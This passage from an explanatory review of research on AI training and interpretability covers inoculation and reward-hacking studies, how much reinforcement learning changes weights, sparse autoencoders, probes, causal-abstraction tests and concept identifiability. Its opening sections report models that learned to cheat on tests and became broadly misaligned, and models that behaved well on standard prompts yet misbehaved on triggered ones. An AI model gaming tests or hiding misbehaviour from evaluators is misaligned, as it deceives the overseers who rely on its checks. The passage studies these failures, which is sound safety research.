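They also tried to give the model the same message before it learned to cheat, by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that described cheating as a helpful way to find faults in tests. The model then gave answers supporting this view, even under hostile questioning. Yet once it had learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, so its answers about cheating did not reveal how it would generalise from learning to cheat. A similar set of documents did create a new association, between cheating and a preference for judging actions by their consequences. Jose and Stastny suggest that the method can add associations but is too weak to override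 existing ones.

Inoculation may also hide misbehaviour instead of preventing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that inoculated models seemed well behaved on standard questions but misbehaved when the prompt resembled the training instruction, even if the prompt meant the opposite. The effect was weaker but still present when models trained on their own answers or on examples with written reasoning. Those conditions are closer to reinforcement learning, though all the experiments used supervised fine-tuning.

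Mixing in harmless data had a similar effect. In one test, 20% of GPT-4o's training examples were insecure code and the rest were ordinary helpful conversations. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions, but when it was told to format its answers as Python code, 22.3% of them were misaligned.

On this reading, the instruction affects when the model misbehaves but not what it has learned about misbehaviour. Both readings predict good behaviour on ordinary prompts, so tests using only those prompts can't distinguish them.

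### How much does reinforcement learning change?

If reinforcement learning barely alters a model, most of the model's concepts must come from pretraining. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan et al., 2025) compared the weights of ten models before and after such training. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights had not changed. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86% were unchanged after more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% of weights unchanged. The sets of weights changed in two runs with different random seeds overlapped by about 60%, compared with 37% by chance.

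Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the small changes mainly to training on text close to what the model would already write. Supervised training on a model's own best answers had a similar effect, so the outcome reward itself does not seem to be the cause. Some of the unchanged weights may also have received updates too small to register, because in the number format these models use, a weight near 0.1 can change only in steps of about 0.0005.

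Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, propose that among the solutions to a new task, reinforcement learning is biased toward those whose outputs stay closest to the original model's. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compared internal features before and after training and found that reinforcement learning added or removed few, while supervised fine-tuning created many and erased others. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) points out that such comparisons can mislead if researchers train a separate feature-finding tool on each version of a model, because each tool numbers its features arbitrarily.

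*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning mainly draws out existing abilities or also creates new ones. But even if every concept comes from pretraining, the reward can change which of them guides the model's behaviour, and a small change to the weights may be enough. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) cites a study in which training on preference comparisons caused a model to bypass an existing ability without removing it.

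Jose and Stastny's models all started from the same pretrained network and learned to cheat for the same reward, but a sentence or two in the training prompt affected whether they also became misaligned. The models inherited the same concepts, so those concepts alone can't explain the difference.

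## Can a model's concepts be established after training?

Outcomes may not determine which concept guides a model, but a developer with the trained network can also record its activations, which carry far more information than its answers. For example, a linear probe could tell the two stop-or-go networks apart even though their outputs were identical. Still, several accounts of a model's concepts may fit its activations equally well.

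Researchers commonly look for concepts in activations with linear probes, which need labelled inputs, or sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which don't. An SAE's encoder turns an activation vector into a longer list of features, most of them zero for any given input, and its decoder rebuilds the vector by adding up the directions of the active features. Researchers hope that each feature represents one concept.

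Neither tool necessarily gives a unique answer. Suppose two activations are equal in every labelled scene. Probe weights of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½) then make the same predictions, so the labels can't show which of the two activations the later layers use, if they use either.

Suppose that a pedestrian adds (1, 0) to a model's activations and a red light adds (0, 1). An SAE with one feature for each direction needs two active features to represent a scene with both. If it has room for a third feature, (1, 1), it needs only one for that scene, and it reconstructs the activations for every scene just as accurately. Training favours this sparser solution, but its "pedestrian" feature is now off whenever a pedestrian appears with a red light.

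### Thousands of explanations for one small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counts the explanations that fit a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes the XOR of two bits. Several algorithms can compute XOR. One checks whether at least one bit is 1 and whether both bits are 1, then answers yes if the first is true and the second is false. Another checks whether only the first bit is 1 and whether only the second bit is 1, then answers yes if either is true.

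The researchers first found 85 circuits, parts of the network that still give every right answer when the rest is removed. They then tried to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

The researchers also searched in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. They tested these neurons with interchange interventions, which involve running the network on one input, replacing the chosen activations with those from a second input, and checking whether the answer changes as it would in the algorithm. They tried only two algorithms, and both passed perfectly, with 159 different placements in total.

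Some of these explanations may not conflict. If a network computes the same gate twice, both placements of the gate are correct, although Méloux and colleagues count them as incompatible. The finding that two different algorithms passed is harder to dismiss.

Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once lowered this number, up to about four gates, much as adding tasks rules out shortcuts. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

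Preferring simple explanations still left more than one. Méloux and colleagues also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique, since one that predicts and controls a network may be good enough. This seems right as long as the remaining explanations give the same predictions in the cases someone cares about, but their predictions may differ when an engineer edits the network or gives it unfamiliar inputs.

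### Reading an algorithm into a network

Instead of replacing whole neurons in an interchange intervention, researchers often transform the activations with an invertible map, swap some of the new coordinates, and transform the result back. They usually allow only rotations because they assume that networks encode concepts as directions.

Without such a limit, the test rules out almost nothing. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that some invertible map aligns any algorithm with any network that computes the same outputs, if four further conditions hold:

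- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Every layer keeps all the information about the input.
- Every layer has some activations that would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

Roughly speaking, the map itself can then carry out the algorithm's computation. The activations reveal the whole input, so the map can calculate the algorithm's variables from them. After a swap, it can output activations that make the model produce whatever answer the algorithm requires.

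Sutter and colleagues tested this on language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Each text introduced two people and then said that one gave something to the other, and the model had to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order of the names. With flexible nonlinear maps, the alignment was perfect even in models with random weights, which can't do the task. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer nonlinear map scored almost perfectly both before and after that point, while a linear map's score rose roughly as the model's performance improved.

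That pattern makes linear maps look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify this intuition formally. A practical argument for it is that later layers can easily read linearly encoded information. However, some small recurrent networks store sequences in nonlinear codes, which a linear map would miss.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) reply in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that we should choose the map according to what we want to explain. They accept that any map that passes the test gives real control over the network, and that the network therefore implements the algorithm in a minimal sense. But a good explanation should also predict behaviour in new cases. Suppose a child sees two pairs of face pictures and can judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the pictures match in both pairs or in neither. If the child does this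 by first comparing the pictures within each pair, the same method should work when arrows replace the faces.

The nonlinear maps did badly by this standard, scoring low when Sutter and colleagues tested them on names that were not in the maps' training data. Geiger and colleagues cite a study by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how models would handle variations of a task.

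### Linear maps can mislead too

Allowing only linear maps doesn't remove the problem entirely. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) aligned a language model with the rule that "man" takes a singular verb and "woman" takes a plural verb, which no competent English speaker follows.

A small example shows how this is possible. Let g be −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one, and let the model choose a plural verb only if another coordinate, n, is positive. Both "man" and "woman" are singular, so n is −1 for each. An invertible linear map turns these coordinates into g and n − g. If we replace the g of "man" with that of "woman" and keep n − g fixed, n rises from −1 to 1 and the model writes "are", as if it used gender to choose the verb. The map created that connection, since the model itself never uses g to choose the verb.

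The paper's second case is more worrying because researchers had seriously proposed the variable. In two-digit addition, a model might record whether to carry a one. In 27 + 64 = 91, changing this record to "no carry" should give 81. The researchers found a linear map for Llama-3.1-8B that reliably changed answers in this way. But when they deleted the two directions it used, the model's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model does not use these directions to add, but not proof, because models can sometimes compensate for deleted parts.

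Both experiments used maps that were slightly more flexible than rotations. Rotations worked much less well, but the paper proves that they can produce the same illusion under stricter conditions. A useful check is to compare the direction that separates the inputs with the direction that changes the output. The two were roughly perpendicular in both misleading cases, but could be aligned when the model actually used a subject's number to choose its verb.

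### What observation and intervention support

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that many disputes of this kind arise because researchers draw causal conclusions from evidence that supports only weaker claims. They distinguish between what we can learn by observing activations, by changing them, and by establishing what would have happened in a particular case. Their running example is a language model's refusal of harmful requests.

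| Evidence | Supported claim | Claim that needs more evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts refusal from a layer's activations | Refusal can be decoded from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | This change affects refusal on the prompts tested | This is the mechanism of refusal, and it will work against new jailbreaks |
| A particular change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt | The change would have worked in that case | It would work for other prompts |

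An SAE belongs in the first row. It finds a sparse set of directions that rebuild the activations, but this doesn't show that the set is unique. Automatic descriptions of its features don't show this either, because they can score highly even when the features come from random structure.

The paper recommends stating which concepts the available evidence can't distinguish, such as sentiment and topic if they always change together in the data. This applies the approach of identifiability theory to an already trained network.

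### Extraction methods with guarantees

Sparse shift autoencoders adapt the idea of learning from pairs that differ in a few factors (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025, *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*). They learn from pairs of texts that differ in several concepts but not all. For example, one text might describe a pretty, pink, matte frame and the other an ugly, grey, metallic one, while both frames are round. Nobody has to label the concepts or say which ones changed.

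The method subtracts one text's activations from the other's and trains an autoencoder to rebuild the difference from as few active features as possible. The proof assumes that the activations are a linear function of the concepts, z = Ac. Concepts that don't change cancel in the subtraction, so the difference depends only on the ones that do. So the model can have far more concepts than activations, as long as there are no more concepts that ever change than activations, and the directions of those concepts are linearly independent.

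Perfect reconstruction then determines the changes up to an invertible linear map. Sparsity removes the remaining ambiguity, as it does when each task uses few factors, so the theorem leaves only the order and scale of the concepts undetermined.

The diversity condition is also the same, with pairs of texts in place of tasks. The sizes of the changes must also vary continuously, which strictly yes-or-no concepts don't satisfy. Without this condition, politeness and formality might always change together by exactly one unit, giving shifts such as (1, 1) and (1, −1). Coordinates rotated by 45 degrees would then be sparser than the correct ones, because they need only one active feature per pair instead of two. The theorem also sets the sparsity limit to the true average number of changes per pair, which developers would rarely know.

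Goyal and colleagues (2025) use a model's behaviour to find *causal differentiating concepts*, which have to change before the model will behave differently, for instance by refusing a request instead of complying. Their method uses activations grouped by behaviour. It can separate the concepts if each switch in behaviour requires changes in only a few of them, and if these vary enough between behaviours. The method recovered known factors in artificial and partly artificial data, and the researchers also applied it to refusal in language models.

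*Concept component analysis* needs only activations from ordinary text. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, model text as the product of hidden concepts with a few possible values each, such as tense or sentiment. They prove that a language model's last-layer representation of a text x is approximately

f(x) ≈ A · (log probabilities of each concept's values, given x) + b

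The proof uses the diversity condition from the softmax theorem. It also assumes that the text almost determines the value of every concept, and that changing the next token changes the probabilities of the concepts only slightly.

This result alone leaves a linear mixture to undo, and there may be more concept values than activations. Liu and colleagues therefore assume that few concept values are likely in any given text, and they apply this assumption to probabilities rather than their logarithms. If a text is in the past tense with probability 0.999 and the other tense with probability 0.001, only the first probability is far from zero. Their logarithms are about −0.001 and −6.9, so penalizing the logarithms would count the wrong tense as active.

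Known results on sparse mixtures then imply that the concepts can be recovered under further conditions, but Liu and colleagues warn that several sparse solutions may still fit real data. They tested 12 versions of the method on Pythia, Gemma and Qwen models, ran a downstream test on 113 data sets, and report advantages over ordinary SAEs. Better scores show that the features are useful but don't establish that the theorem's assumptions hold.

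### How well do the tools work on language models?

*From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests such tools against known concepts. The researchers generated about 382,000 training sentences from a grammar, each labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They could control how often, say, positive sentiment occurred in sentences about science. They then applied probes and several kinds of SAE to Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

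Probes, which are trained on labels, were clearly the best at finding the concepts until the correlation between two concepts exceeded about 0.9. Labels are therefore the better choice for developers who already know which concepts they want. Among the methods without labels, sparse shift autoencoders were at or near the top, and their average score hardly fell even when two concept values always occurred together. That is surprising, because no data could then separate those two values. But the researchers tied together only one pair of values at a time, so a failure on that pair may have had little effect on the average over all the concepts.

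Most SAE features responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. Probes generally needed about ten features to reach their full accuracy.

The researchers then steered the models by changing the feature most closely related to each concept. Based on the scores, this should have affected only the intended concept, but it often affected several. The effect of changing two features at once was almost the sum of their separate effects, so the features did not interfere with one another, and each influenced other concepts on its own. A feature that detects sentiment very well can therefore still be a poor way to control it.

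### When the scores mislead

Most identifiability experiments rely on a few standard scores. The most common, the mean correlation coefficient, pairs each true factor with a different learned coordinate and averages the correlations. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) tested these scores on representations they had built by hand, so they knew in advance what each score should be.

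Correlated factors can make a mixed representation look separated. In the linear ICA example, the two microphones recorded 2s₁ + s₂ and s₁ + s₂. If the sources are independent and have equal variance, the recordings score about 0.80. Raising the correlation between the sources to 0.9 raises the score to 0.98, although the mixing hasn't changed.

This matters for causal representation learning because the factors it studies influence one another. Inflation may explain part of the high correlation that Buchholz and colleagues reported, but not all of it, since an ordinary VAE scored far lower on the same data.

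Small samples cause a different error, because with many coordinates and few samples, some coordinate will match each factor by chance. A representation made of random numbers scored 0.83 with half as many coordinates as samples. Studies of language models often have an even worse ratio, with thousands of activations and only a few hundred labelled texts. Joshi and colleagues recommend reporting the score of a random representation alongside the real one, and Mueller and colleagues included a randomly initialised SAE in their comparison.

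| What the representation does | Mean correlation coefficient | Variance explained by a linear readout |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps one of ten independent factors and drops the rest | 1.0, although nine factors are missing | About 0.1 |
| Mixes all the factors linearly | Below 1, but close to it if the factors are highly correlated | 1.0, although no factor is separate |
| Contains only noise, with few samples | Can be high | Near 0 |

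The second score suits a theorem that guarantees recovery up to a linear map, such as the one by Reizinger and colleagues, but it can't show that individual coordinates match individual factors. A score can also be too low. For example, if a network encodes an angle by its sine and cosine, the two coordinates together determine the angle, but neither correlates perfectly with it. No score that Joshi and colleagues examined was reliable in every setting.

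### Renaming concepts from a few labels

When concepts are recovered only up to their order, each learned concept must still be matched to a human concept that names it. The standard matching algorithm chooses the one-to-one pairing in which learned and human concepts agree best on annotated examples.

Establishing a model's concepts after training can take very few labels. Suppose a network has 21 yes-or-no concepts that are perfectly accurate but in an unknown order. Five annotated scenes could be enough, because five yes-or-no answers form 32 different patterns, so scenes can be chosen that give each concept its own pattern. If the network might also have swapped "yes" and "no" for some concepts, one more scene would be enough to identify the swaps. In practice, more scenes would be needed, because real concepts are not always accurate and real scenes don't come in every combination.

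Renaming concepts one at a time can't fix some reversible errors. A driving network might output "red light only" when there is only a pedestrian, "both" when there is only a red light, and "pedestrian only" when there are both. To undo this, an engineer has to translate each combination of concepts, and the number of combinations doubles with each added concept.

When a model merges scenes by giving them the same concept values, no translation can separate them again, however many labels the engineer collects. Only six of the 27 remappings that fit the stop-or-go labels keep all the combinations distinct, so only those six can be translated.

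A probe trained on pedestrian labels might still recover information from earlier layers that the concept layer has discarded. That would give the engineer a new pedestrian detector, but the network's own decision would still depend on the merged concept.

### Ensembles that disagree

It helps to know which concepts are in doubt before collecting labels for them. A single network's confidence is a poor guide, because the network can be fully confident in a wrong concept. Marconato and colleagues' 2024 ensemble method, *bears* (short for "be aware of reasoning shortcuts"), trains several concept extractors on the same outcome labels and rewards them for assigning different concepts to the same input, as long as their final answers stay correct. It then averages their concept probabilities.

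In the driving example, every extractor must report a clear road for a "go" scene, so the ensemble is certain. In a "stop" scene, one extractor may report a pedestrian and another a red light. If the ensemble contained all 27 possible remappings in equal numbers, it would give a pedestrian a probability of two-thirds in every "stop" scene. If pedestrian labels then ruled out all but four remappings, the ensemble would be certain about pedestrians in every scene and about red lights in scenes without a pedestrian. In scenes with a pedestrian, it would give a red light a probability of one half, so the engineer could see that red lights in those scenes are what to label next.

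Marconato and colleagues found that the method made several neuro-symbolic models less overconfident about their concepts without making their labels less accurate, and that it helped them choose which examples to annotate. But a real ensemble has only a few members, and if training leads all of them to merge the same two concepts despite the reward for disagreeing, they will agree on the wrong answer.
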